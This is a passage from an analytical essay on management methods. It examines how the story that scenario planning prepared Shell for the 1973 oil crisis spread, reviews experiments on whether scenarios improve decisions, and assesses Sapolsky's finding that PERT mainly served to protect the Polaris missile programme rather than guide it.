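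Three books spread the story further, and Fosbrook says that Kleiner ghostwrote all of them. The first began as a disorganised 1,200-page manuscript by Peter Senge, a systems scientist at MIT. Currency published it in 1990 as *The Fifth Discipline*, a bestseller about companies that learn, with Shell as a famous example. In 1991 Currency published *The Art of the Long View* by Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s. By then he sold scenarios as a consultant, so the book advertised his business. Arie de Geus, another former Shell planner, published *The Living Company* in 1997. He compared companies to organisms and offered his old department's scenarios as a model of how they adapt and as the main example for his theory.

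"Ghostwrote" may be too strong. Kleiner's biography on the website Edge, *Art Kleiner*, lists "editorial consultations" for Senge, Schwartz and de Geus, though it also mentions that a journalist ranked him among the top three business ghostwriters. Without the drafts, it is hard to tell which claims about Shell were his. Some of the ideas certainly came before him, since Wack wrote about mental models in 1985 and de Geus published an article called "Planning as Learning" in 1988.

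Kleiner, Senge, Schwartz and de Geus give similar accounts, but Kleiner worked on all four texts and only de Geus was at Shell in 1973. Even if Kleiner's editing was light, the books' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent witnesses would provide.

### Collyns and the Global Business Network

Collyns connects most of these texts. He served on Shell's scenario team from 1972 to 1986, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), an article on the history of the scenarios. After placing Wack's articles, he suggested Wack to Rubin as a subject for her magazine. Fosbrook reports that Collyns was then doing public relations for Shell in New York, while the company was getting bad publicity over oil spills and toxic waste.

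In 1987 Collyns and Schwartz helped found the Global Business Network (GBN), a Californian consulting firm that sold scenarios to large corporations. It grew out of conferences that Shell's planners organised, the first in the Arizona desert, where executives from Shell, Volvo and AT&T paid to talk with biologists, anthropologists and computer scientists.

GBN gave "Consequential Heresies" to the companies it worked for. Kleiner became a GBN member and taught scenario techniques. In 1994 *Wired* published a profile of the firm, titled "Conspiracy of Heretics", by a journalist who was also a member. GBN published Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios, strategy and strategy process* in the first issue of its own periodical. Van der Heijden had led Shell's scenario team and chaired the periodical's advisory board.

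The story could still be true. Former Shell planners knew more about scenarios than anyone else, and people who believe in a method often start a business to spread it. But Rubin needed a hero and GBN needed a famous precedent. The story already provided both, so nobody in this chain had much reason to check whether Shell's refinery managers had really changed their plans.

GBN also sold its clients a rather different method from Shell's. Many consultants cross two uncertainties in a two-by-two grid to produce four futures. Wilkinson and Kupers say such grids were never central to Shell's practice, and that people associate them with Shell because Schwartz promoted them at GBN. Wack had used a similar grid in his early experiment in France, and found that it improved the planners' understanding but did little to help anyone make decisions. Collyns himself complained in 2002 that a method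 built on years of research had turned into three- or four-day workshops. So even if scenarios had saved Shell in 1973, a company that bought a short workshop in 1995 would have had little reason to expect the same benefit.

GBN profited from the technology boom of the 1990s and did not foresee the crash in 2000. Monitor Group, the consulting firm that bought GBN, later went bankrupt. These events are poor evidence against scenario planning, just as Shell's rise is poor evidence for it, because a firm's fortunes have too many other causes.

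Shell also paid for an official company history, published in 2007. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson grants that it contained some criticism of the scenarios but says the historians played it down. Keetie Sluyterman, who wrote the volume on this period, made a more modest claim than the billions of dollars in Shell's anniversary book. Wilkinson and Kupers report her view that Shell was perhaps quicker than other companies to notice changes in markets and culture.

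Anyone checking the story has to use an archive that people in the story put together. Collyns and Wilkinson gave Oxford's business school Wack's papers, which had been in GBN's office in The Hague, and the school added Kleiner's papers in 2016. Former Shell planners also set up the school's scenario course for executives. Fosbrook's sceptical account draws on the same archive and on conversations with Kleiner, Rubin and Collyns, so it depends partly on their candour.

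### Many citations, few sources

Many university researchers repeated the story, though they were in a good position to test it. Fosbrook lists books and articles by anthropologists, literary scholars and historians, several of them critics of big business, and finds that all rely heavily on Kleiner and on Wack's two articles. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, for example, takes its history of scenario planning entirely from Kleiner's book *The Age of Heretics*.

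Insiders often wrote the articles in management journals. *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell* (Schoemaker and van der Heijden, 1992) described how Shell had tried to make scenarios more meaningful to its line managers. Paul Schoemaker ran a consulting firm and appears, with Collyns and Jefferson, in a video on Shell's website about the scenarios' influence.

A recent teaching case has the same problem. *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023), by researchers at two French engineering schools, cites works about Shell's scenarios in twelve of its notes. Ten of those notes cite Shell itself or an author who had worked there, and three of the ten cite Wack.

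Cabanes and colleagues make a more specific claim about the scenarios' role in a decision than most of the legend does. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refining, wanted to build more cracking plants, which turn heavy fuel oil into petrol and other light products. Drivers have no easy substitute for petrol, whereas a power station can burn coal, so Choufoer expected light products to hold their value if oil became expensive. The scenarios supported his case, and Shell was "ready to act" when the price rose. But the idea was apparently Choufoer's own, and the passage cites only a book by van der Heijden. Shell's investment papers would be much better evidence.

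Gossip can gain authority in this way too. In a 1997 study, the anthropologist Robbie Davis-Floyd quoted Betty Sue Flowers's description of Wack as "a kind of wild man" who meditated on his office floor in a haze of incense. Flowers edited Shell's scenarios in the 1990s, about a decade after Wack had left, so she was probably passing on what colleagues had told her. By 2013, the incense and the image of Wack as a guru were in Shell's anniversary book, so a reader who checked the colourful story against the company's official account would find that they matched.

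Retellings also tend to leave out the original caveats. The table compares how five texts describe Shell's readiness for 1973. Kleiner wrote the second, *The man who saw the future*, for strategy+business, a magazine owned by a consulting firm. The management scholar David Teece wrote the fourth, *In a World Undergoing Seismic Change, Corporations Need to Think Long-Term* (2022), for another consulting firm's magazine.

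| Year | Text | Wording | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Introductory note to Wack | "prepared for the eventuality—if not the timing—of the 1973 oil crisis" | Timing unknown; Wack adds that at most a third of decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios |
| 2003 | strategy+business | Scenarios "alerted" Shell's directors "in advance" | Some managers resisted; Shell often ignored its scenarios |
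| 2013 | Shell | "the global economy was shocked by a major oil crisis. Shell wasn't." | Scenarios were "never absolute predictions" |
| 2022 | Teece | "well prepared for the 1973 oil crisis" | Scenarios are not forecasts |
| 2023 | Cabanes and colleagues | "how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis" (title) | Shell "seemed" to have anticipated it; the aim was not to predict |

Teece's opening follows the 1985 note closely, including its praise of Shell for selling its surplus oil in 1981 before prices fell. But Teece leaves out the note's qualifier "if not the timing" and Wack's admission that most of the company had not acted on the first scenarios. These five texts are only examples, so they don't show how often writers drop such caveats.

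The loss was also uneven. Kleiner's 2003 article contains more doubts than Shell's 2013 book. He thought the scenarios could have spared Shell some very expensive investments if its managers had listened. Yet he also wrote, without giving a source, that the planners had warned of oil at up to $10 a barrel, well above the highest price Jefferson quotes from the January 1973 scenarios.

Shell's book quotes a warning from 1972 that a sharp price rise might come "at any moment in the next few years", but it does not identify the source. If the words come from a planning document of that year, they are evidence from the time, which most retellings lack.

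### Scenario planning as a management fashion

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, offered a general explanation for reputations like this one in *Management Fashion* (1996). He defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of good management. Shareholders, employees and others expect managers to run their organisations rationally and to keep improving them. Managers often can't tell which techniques would do this, so they follow consulting firms, management gurus, business publishers and business schools, which Abrahamson called fashion setters. Fashion setters compete to notice what worries managers and to persuade them that a particular technique is both sensible and new.

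All four kinds of fashion setter helped spread Shell's story, and some people played several of these roles at once. The theory also helps explain why managers were receptive. Leading economic forecasters had made large mistakes in the 1970s and early 1980s, which Wack listed at the start of his first article. Managers who had stopped trusting forecasts still had to plan, and scenarios were a respectable alternative. Shell's name then made scenarios seem proven. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report which estimated that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process.

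Abrahamson's theory explains less well why scenario planning has lasted so long. He expected fashions to pass, but the consulting firm Bain found a surge in the use of scenarios after the attacks of September 2001, and 65 percent of companies in a later Bain survey expected to use them in 2011. Managers may keep returning to scenarios because they help, or because the exercise is cheap and enjoyable and few companies measure what it achieves. We can't tell which from Abrahamson's theory, because it explains why managers adopt a technique, not whether it works.

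### The defence that scenarios were never predictions

Former Shell staff respond that the legend misunderstands what scenarios are for. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, and they write that its work "has never really been about predicting the future". One planner recalled that when oil prices rose and colleagues congratulated the team on getting it right, the planners replied that they were "personal trainers", not forecasters. In *The Essence of Scenarios*, their book on the same history, Wilkinson and Kupers add that the scenarios were never meant to produce explicit strategy. Shell's website likewise describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions" and says they are not the company's business plan.

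They also concede that they know of "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did, and they call the usual account of the 1970s "mythology". They think scenarios about a particular project or country have led to better decisions, but that the famous global ones have created value "only indirectly". Shell came close to closing the scenario operation at least three times.

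The defence predates historians' suspicion. DuMoulin, Eyre and Bénard presented scenarios as aids to thinking before the legend took shape, and Wack put changing managers' perceptions at the centre of his account. The defence is therefore a more accurate description of what the planners were usually trying to do than the claim that Shell predicted the oil crisis.

It fits 1973 less well, and "never" is too strong. By then, according to Wack himself, his team considered the disruption certain, which was a prediction and a fairly good one.

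The defence also makes it easy to claim credit without risking blame. In its anniversary book, Shell writes that its scenarios could not predict the date of the Arab Spring of 2011 but had highlighted conditions that made uprisings more likely. If the Middle East had stayed calm, nobody would have counted the scenarios as wrong.

Kleiner's 2003 article describes a failure that did not hurt the method's reputation. At the height of the dot-com boom, he helped an internet service provider write four scenarios. The company thrived in three of them, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet businesses. The managers paid little attention to Gruel, and the company did not survive. Kleiner blamed himself for not working harder on their "mental maps". He may be right, but if scenarios work only when they change minds, and we judge whether minds changed by how the company fared,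 no bankruptcy could count as evidence against scenarios. Kleiner also thought that the companies best at this kind of thinking tend to avoid publicity for fear of imitators, which would mean that the best evidence for it is hidden too.

Claims about perception are therefore harder to test than forecasts, but they can be tested. Wilkinson and Kupers are right that nobody can know in advance whether one decision is better than another, but Shell has known for decades how its 1973 decisions turned out. Some of the other benefits Wilkinson and Kupers list, such as making leaders comfortable with ambiguity, are too vague to check until someone says what a comfortable leader would do differently.

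Wack's central claim, that the scenarios changed how managers saw the oil market, is more precise. If it is true, the managers' demand forecasts and building plans should have changed too. Since Shell introduced the method in stages, a researcher with access to the files could check whether the national companies that started in 1972 lowered their forecasts before October 1973 while the others did not. Those early companies were large and may already have been better informed, so the researcher would also need their forecasts from before 1972. If their forecasts were as optimistic as the others' until Wack's team visited, and then fell, that would be good evidence for his claim, whether or not anyone at Shell had predicted the crisis.

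## Experiments on whether scenario planning improves decisions

Wack thought scenarios work by changing how managers see the future. Researchers can test this without Shell's files by recording what people think before and after they use scenarios, but for a long time hardly anyone did. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all of them on students.

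### Three workshops with transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with people who worked in transport. Three American agencies wanted advice on freight infrastructure for the next thirty years. Each held a one-day workshop and invited experts, including owners of freight carriers, transport executives and government planners.

A few days before the workshop, the experts filled in a questionnaire about the investments the agency was considering. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while giving every scenario a similar mix of shippers, carriers and officials. On the morning of the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need. The experts then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and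 answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results, looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

The table compares the answers from before the workshop with those from the end of the day. A judgment counts as changed if the expert gave a different recommendation or level of confidence.

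| Host | What the experts judged | Pairs of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transportation department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgments changed; the share held with high certainty stayed at 46% |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% of judgments changed; average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transportation agency | Strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Choice of the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

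Most judgments changed, but the experts' average confidence stayed the same. The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After the morning session at the port, when the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments were more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent were less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts changed only 37 percent of the judgments they had been certain about beforehand.

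The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. We therefore don't know how many answers would have changed if the experts had discussed freight for a day without scenarios, or had answered the same questions twice. Random changes wouldn't line up with the scenarios, so the pattern at the port is better evidence than the number of changes. But the same people whose opinions the researchers were tracking also voted on which investments were useful. If a persuasive speaker talked a group into liking a rail line, its members would probably have voted for the line and rated it higher on the questionnaire, whatever their scenario.

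At the federal agency, the experts chose between four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money for a whole type of infrastructure. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent. The researchers' statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, but they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. The questionnaire also told the experts how flexible each strategy was, so after a day spent on uncertainty, some may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

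### Why a changed judgment may not be a better one

Suppose two experts hold the same opinion of a planned port terminal. One is randomly assigned to a scenario where trade booms and the other to one where trade collapses. By lunchtime, one is keener on the terminal and the other is less keen. They can't both have moved closer to the truth, because their opinions of the same terminal moved in opposite directions. Comparing the scenarios in the afternoon may help, but the researchers could not check whether it does, because it will take decades to find out which investments were wise.

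A more flexible plan is not always better, either. An agency that leaves its money uncommitted can adapt to events, but it may build a badly needed bridge years late. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts still preferred specific projects because American infrastructure was in poor condition and needed investment whatever happened. If those experts were right, some of the others who switched to flexible strategies made a mistake.

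The researchers said they were testing only whether scenarios affect judgment. But the published summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, which presents the research to managers, says that participants' choices tended to become more "focused on long-term value", which the workshops did not measure.

### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

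Advocates of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence, but two early experiments with students seemed to give opposite results. Schoemaker (1993) reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 students read one scenario, two or none, and then made forecasts for the next fifty years, including one of the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

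Both results could be right, because the experiments measured different things. A student who expects between 400 and 600 murders a year might read two vivid stories, widen her range to between 300 and 900, and still feel she understands the subject better. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them to think again.

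The students may also have differed in how well they knew their subjects. Phadnis and colleagues write that Schoemaker's students forecast business issues they had chosen, such as profit margins. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, write that he asked them about matters outside their expertise, such as the medal count at a coming Olympics. He ran several experiments, so both descriptions may be accurate.

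Schoemaker's explanation relied on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than one of the events in it. He thought that scenarios make extreme futures seem more likely through this mistake, which counteracts overconfidence. Derbyshire and colleagues report that they failed to replicate his findings in a similar experiment, and that the freight workshops did not replicate them either. Schoemaker objected to their use of the workshops. His objection was reasonable, because the workshops recorded confidence in recommendations, not the width of ranges around forecasts. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) agreed in a reply to their critics that his 1993 article had not directly tested the conjunction fallacy.

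A more recent experiment suggests that the wording of a scenario exercise affects how extreme people's estimates are. In a common form of scenario planning, people are asked for extreme but "plausible" outcomes, in the hope that they will think beyond what is probable. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked some participants for "probable" extreme values of quantities such as coronavirus deaths in Britain, others for "plausible" ones and the rest for "surprising" ones. Answers were no more extreme for "plausible" than for "probable", but they were more extreme for "surprising". Asking for surprising values could therefore help when people's ranges are too narrow, as they often are, although a more extreme estimate can also be further from the truth.

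### Experiments with a right answer

To show that scenarios improve judgment, researchers need a task on which they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, a mistake by almost any standard. They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, a partial one or a control group, and found that scenario planning reduced the bias. They also reported better decisions, but according to Phadnis and colleagues the students had rated their own decisions. People may rate their decisions highly simply because they have just worked through an elaborate procedure.

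*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. This is the best evidence that scenarios can improve a decision. But the exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. If the same is true of companies, scenarios will help least where managers' past success makes them slowest to change.

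Scenarios can also make judgment worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to make. The students saw twenty weeks of sales, which the researchers generated by adding random noise to a constant 125 units. Randomly chosen students also received best-case and worst-case scenarios. Those without scenarios missed the true average by 17 units, and those with scenarios by 23 or 24. A standard forecasting program missed by 11. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were just as overconfident as the others.

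The students seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just gone up by chance, the optimistic scenario gave them a reason to expect another rise. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes a related problem. People made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen an opposite scenario.

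Goodwin and colleagues' test put scenarios at a disadvantage, because average demand never changed and the stories contained no useful information about it. Reading two short stories is also much less than a full scenario exercise. But the business game gave scenarios an advantage, because players could succeed only by changing course. An exercise that makes people more inclined to expect change should help when the market has changed and hurt when a manager is looking at noise. A company usually doesn't know which situation it is in, and we can't tell from these experiments how often scenarios would help it.

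### Companies that use scenarios

Researchers have also studied whether companies that use scenarios do better. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two studies that linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, because stronger firms may be more likely to practise scenario planning.

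Size could also explain the link, because large companies can more easily afford planners and may have cheaper credit and stronger brands. Companies also choose whether to use the method. In a survey by Linneman and Klein, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios by 1981, and those that planned further ahead used them more. If far-sighted managers both write scenarios and invest well, their companies will prosper even if the scenarios contribute nothing.

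A better study would follow companies for years and check whether their results improved after they adopted scenario planning, compared with similar companies that had not yet adopted it. Phadnis and colleagues say researchers can't do this with public data, because firms often keep their planning methods private. Large studies of any kind are so rare that the review *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* could not combine their results statistically.

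### What researchers could borrow from medicine

Doctors face similar difficulties in finding out whether a treatment works, since patients differ and recover for many reasons. In the book chapter *Evaluating effects of scenario planning*, Phadnis argues that researchers can learn from how medicine deals with these difficulties. He describes 13 ways to evaluate scenario planning, each modelled on a kind of medical research. The methods differ in their purpose, the people or things studied, and the data needed.

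Doctors often study a rare disease by comparing the histories of people who have it with those of similar people who don't. A researcher could likewise match companies that were unprepared for the pandemic with similar companies that coped, and check planning documents from 2019 to see which had used scenarios.

A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. A company could randomly choose twenty of its forty regional offices to hold a scenario workshop this year, and give the others an equally long session of ordinary planning. Researchers could then compare the offices' budgets and forecasts, which would fill the biggest gap in the freight studies. They would have to stop the offices from sharing their scenarios, a problem Derbyshire and colleagues raise about experiments inside a single organisation. Their ideal experiment would study a real scenario exercise in one company and be repeated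 in several others.

Phadnis's approach can't test scenario planning as a single treatment, the way a drug trial can give every patient the same pill. Researchers have counted 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios, and a result for one may not apply to the others. It is also unknown how much people should use scenarios. The freight experts used them for one day, while companies such as Shell use them year after year, and Phadnis and colleagues had no data on how long the effect lasts.

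### Which claims have support

The adoption claim is the easiest to support, since many large companies reported using scenarios by 1981. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) reports that interest is rising again. The experiments provide no evidence on adherence, because the researchers ran the exercises themselves and could make sure people took part.

The claim that scenario planning improves decisions has partial support. Scenarios changed choices in the business game and probably some of the freight experts' recommendations. But the experts were not accountable for their advice, and Phadnis and colleagues did not report whether the agencies built anything different because of it.

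Scenario planning has not been proven to improve outcomes for real organisations. In their introduction to a special issue on the method, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, including Phadnis and Schoemaker, call it "critical for strategists" in times of radical uncertainty. The experiments don't justify the word "critical", but they don't justify calling the method ineffective either, since two of the three tests with a right answer favoured it and hardly anyone has looked for benefits in working companies.

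## PERT and the Polaris missile: a planning method that kept auditors away

PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a method for scheduling large projects when nobody knows exactly how long each task will take. The US Navy's Special Projects Office developed it with the contractors Booz Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed while building Polaris, a nuclear missile that a submerged submarine could fire. Polaris arrived about three years early, and the Navy gave PERT much of the credit. This claim is easier to check than the one about Shell's scenarios, because PERT produced regular computer reports for managers to act on. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people on the programme to find out who had used those reports.

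### How the method works

Before PERT, the Navy Special Projects Office already had a system for tracking progress, and its *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) lists that system's faults. Milestones such as "successful test" meant different things to the Navy and its contractors. Charts described each part of the missile as in "good shape" or as having a "minor weakness", but didn't show which tasks depended on which. A small delay could therefore go unnoticed until it held up something important.

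PERT starts with a network that shows these dependencies. The engineers responsible for each task give three estimates of how long it will take: an optimistic one (a), the most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b). The expected time is (a + 4m + b)/6, an average that counts the most likely estimate four times. The variance, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is ((b − a)/6)².

Suppose a small missile project has four tasks, with times in weeks:

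| Task | Must wait for | a | m | b | Expected time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the motor | nothing | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2.78 |
| B. Build and test the motor | A | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 4.00 |
| C. Build the guidance unit | nothing | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 2.78 |
| D. Assemble the missile | B and C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 |

The motor chain, A–B–D, should take 7 + 10 + 3 = 20 weeks, and the guidance chain, C–D, should take 15 + 3 = 18. The longer chain is the critical path, so any delay on it is expected to delay the whole project. The guidance unit has two weeks of slack. A manager who added up only the most likely times would get 18 weeks for both chains and might miss that the motor was the bigger risk to the schedule.

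PERT also estimates the chance of meeting a deadline. The variances on the critical path sum to 6.89, giving a standard deviation of about 2.6 weeks. If the total time follows a normal distribution, the project has a 78 percent chance of finishing within 22 weeks. In the Navy's worked example, the final event was due in week 82 but expected in week 92, so it had only a 5 percent chance of being on time.

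These probabilities tend to be too optimistic because the calculation ignores every path except the critical one. In the four-task project, the guidance unit has about one chance in four of finishing after the motor, and allowing for this raises the expected total to about 20.5 weeks. The error can be much larger in a big network, and the Navy thought the Polaris network might need 5,000 events. If ten independent branches each have a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be is only 35 percent.

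*PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulations to examine such errors in textbook examples and found them serious enough to question whether the estimates were useful. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) complained that after half a century project managers still had no easy-to-use system with validated probabilities. The Navy's team acknowledged in 1958 that the results depended on the engineers' judgment. Even if its probabilities are wrong, a PERT network can help people see which tasks depend on others.

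### Publicity and adoption

Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the Special Projects Office, began publicising PERT as "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age" in mid-1958, when the Navy was only starting to apply it to selected parts of the missile. In January 1960, six months before the missile was ready, the Navy magazine All Hands credited PERT and the Special Projects Office ("SP") in the headline *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt*. When the first Polaris was launched that year, the press gave PERT almost as much coverage as the launch.

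Laufer and Russell, who write about project management, take that comparison from the historian Peter Morris. Morris also counted 139 US government documents on PERT by 1962 and nearly 1,000 books and articles by 1964. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) lists many of the adopters. The Defense Department and NASA issued a joint guide to PERT/COST, a version that added costs, in June 1962. The Air Force tried PERT on the F-111 aircraft, General Electric supplied PERT programs for its computers, and the organisers of the 1968 Winter Olympics in Grenoble used it to plan the athletes' village.

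The Defense Department adopted PERT/COST before finding out whether it worked. Robert Hamilton, who helped the Air Force introduce it, described what happened in an interview, *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990). The Army, Navy and Air Force were each to try it on one programme, and the department would choose the best version. Hamilton's employer, the research organisation MITRE, was to write the criteria. Before MITRE had settled how to judge the trials, the department declared PERT/COST a great success and made it compulsory for large programmes. Air Force managers then looked for reasons to be excused, so that, as Hamilton put it, PERT/COST was "universal on a case-by-case basis". He thought the department made it optional in the 1970s.

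### Sapolsky's search for someone who used it

Sapolsky (1972) wrote *The Polaris System Development* to explain how a government bureaucracy had done something difficult well, not to discredit the programme. According to a blog post, *It’s time to Replace Project Management and PERT*, the Navy sponsored his study and gave him full access to the Polaris team. The post is a weak source, but his interviews show that he reached people throughout the programme.

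None of the contractors' executives told him they had used the data from the original PERT system. Many thought the Navy's technical officers and engineers had. The officers and engineers denied it and suggested that the programme evaluators had used it. The evaluators suggested the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants, who thought it must have been someone else.

Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. He also found that the Special Projects Office benefited greatly from the belief that PERT worked, and deliberately encouraged that belief. The office's technical managers resisted PERT until they realised that Raborn cared more about appearing to use it than about using it. Sapolsky thought PERT spread so widely because managers in government and business were unsure how to run their organisations, which made them quick to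 adopt techniques of little use.

The interviews are strong evidence against the claim that PERT's reports changed decisions on Polaris. If the reports had regularly affected decisions, someone should have remembered reading them. But the answers are recollections, and engineers may have been reluctant to credit a computer for their work. The interviews are weaker evidence about the effect of drawing the network. An engineer could have noticed while drawing it that two tasks clashed, fixed the problem and never looked at a printout.

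PERT does not seem to have begun as a fraud. The 1958 report reads like a sincere attempt to fix a poor tracking system, and it expresses concern about burdening researchers with paperwork. The Navy exaggerated when it described PERT to outsiders.

### How a reputation could protect the programme

Congress and the government's auditors could not easily judge whether a new solid-fuel rocket motor was on schedule, but they could see whether the people in charge looked competent. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, reviews four strategies that Sapolsky thought the programme's supporters used to protect it. They distinguished Polaris from competing weapons, brought potential opponents into its leadership, and gave up short-term gains for lasting support. They also introduced management techniques, including PERT, that "appear to indicate unique managerial competence",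 which helped the office win the freedom to run its own affairs.

Hamilton heard much the same from the Navy when he visited the Polaris office to see whether the Air Force should copy PERT. Someone there told him that PERT was little help to project managers, who already knew their plans and problems, but was exceptionally valuable for presenting the programme to Congress, because the charts made it look as if managers were on top of every detail and their requests for money were reasonable. An official who believed this had less reason to send in auditors or demand changes, and the engineers could get on with their work.

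Sapolsky concluded that "whirling computers, brightly colored charts, and fast talking public relations officers" had given the office a truly effective management system. He thought the parts of the system didn't have to work, or even exist, as long as certain people believed in them for long enough. So PERT may have helped Polaris arrive early after all, by protecting its budget and independence.

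The claim that PERT kept auditors away also needs a counterfactual, because Polaris was urgent and Congress might have left it alone without any charts. Hamilton's story is good evidence of what the Navy's staff believed about Congress, but weaker evidence of what Congress would have done. A researcher could test the claim by comparing how often auditors and budget officials intervened in Polaris and in an equally urgent missile programme that did not use PERT.

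Not every official was overly impressed by PERT, even after it became famous. Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT* (2019) quotes a 1962 congressional hearing in which Representative Holifield called it "very sound in concept". David Bell, the government's budget director, agreed that it was an orderly way to set out the steps in a project, but added, "There is no magic in it." He fairly described it as a way to plan work and identify when decisions were needed.

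### Other reasons Polaris was early

According to Pryce, Sapolsky credited Polaris's success to the perceived strategic need for the missile, the competence of the Special Projects Office, and a cautious technical approach. Because the design did not depend on a fundamental advance in technology, the designers could more easily deliver what they had promised. The technical explanation is the easiest to test, because engineers can compare the design with what was already possible in 1955.

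Competence is harder to judge after a success. Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday, whom Laufer and Russell quote, attribute Polaris's success to "inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment". They may be right, but the halo effect would lead people to say the same of almost any successful team, so the evidence for leadership is no better than the evidence for PERT.

The dates also weaken the case for crediting PERT. The Navy set up the Special Projects Office in late 1955 and had its missile in July 1960, but the PERT project began only on 27 January 1958. Chao illustrates the rapid progress of Polaris with a *New York Times* article published six days earlier, in which one admiral called the progress "amazing" and another "tremendous". PERT could still have speeded up the last two years, but it can't explain the progress made before it began.

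### The case for PERT as a planning aid

Forty years later, the Swedish management researcher Mats Engwall returned to the case in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (2012). He agrees that PERT never played the role in Polaris usually credited to it, but he describes three things that planning techniques can do besides producing accurate schedules. They can give people in different specialities something common to coordinate around, win trust and legitimacy, and make the future seem predictable.

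A shared network could have helped the programme's roughly 250 main contractors and 9,000 subcontractors coordinate, even if people didn't use the computer's output. MIT's summary of Sapolsky's book leaves room for such a benefit, since it calls PERT "as much a device to protect the program" from interference as an effective management tool. Evidence that contractors on Polaris coordinated better because of their networks would strengthen this defence considerably.

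Practitioners elsewhere have found PERT useful, mostly at the planning stage. Charles Enright, who had planned missile projects at the Martin company, liked it because it forced people to think through how tasks depended on each other. Ronald Lehrer said that General Electric used it from about 1960 to build plans from the bottom up, and that this encouraged people to be honest about what they could do. Hamilton said one of its main benefits was to "minimize surprises". All three thought it less useful for controlling work once a project had begun, and Hamilton called PERT/COST "murderous" at that stage. He also remembered a Navy captain who saw no need for PERT on a small project because he had three good people who were always on the phone.

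These men had spent much of their careers on such systems and had no similar projects without them to compare against. Their praise is more believable because they also had criticisms, but it is still only testimony. PERT's value for planning is therefore unproven, though there is good evidence that its reports did little to guide decisions on Polaris. Sapolsky's interviews don't show how a builder with an honestly drawn network and a small team would do.

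### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer a general explanation for why the Navy and its contractors would keep producing the reports even if hardly anyone used them. They argue that some procedures become accepted signs of a properly run organisation. Organisations adopt them because doing so brings trust, money and protection from charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan call these procedures "myths" because people take their value for granted, though the procedures may still be useful.

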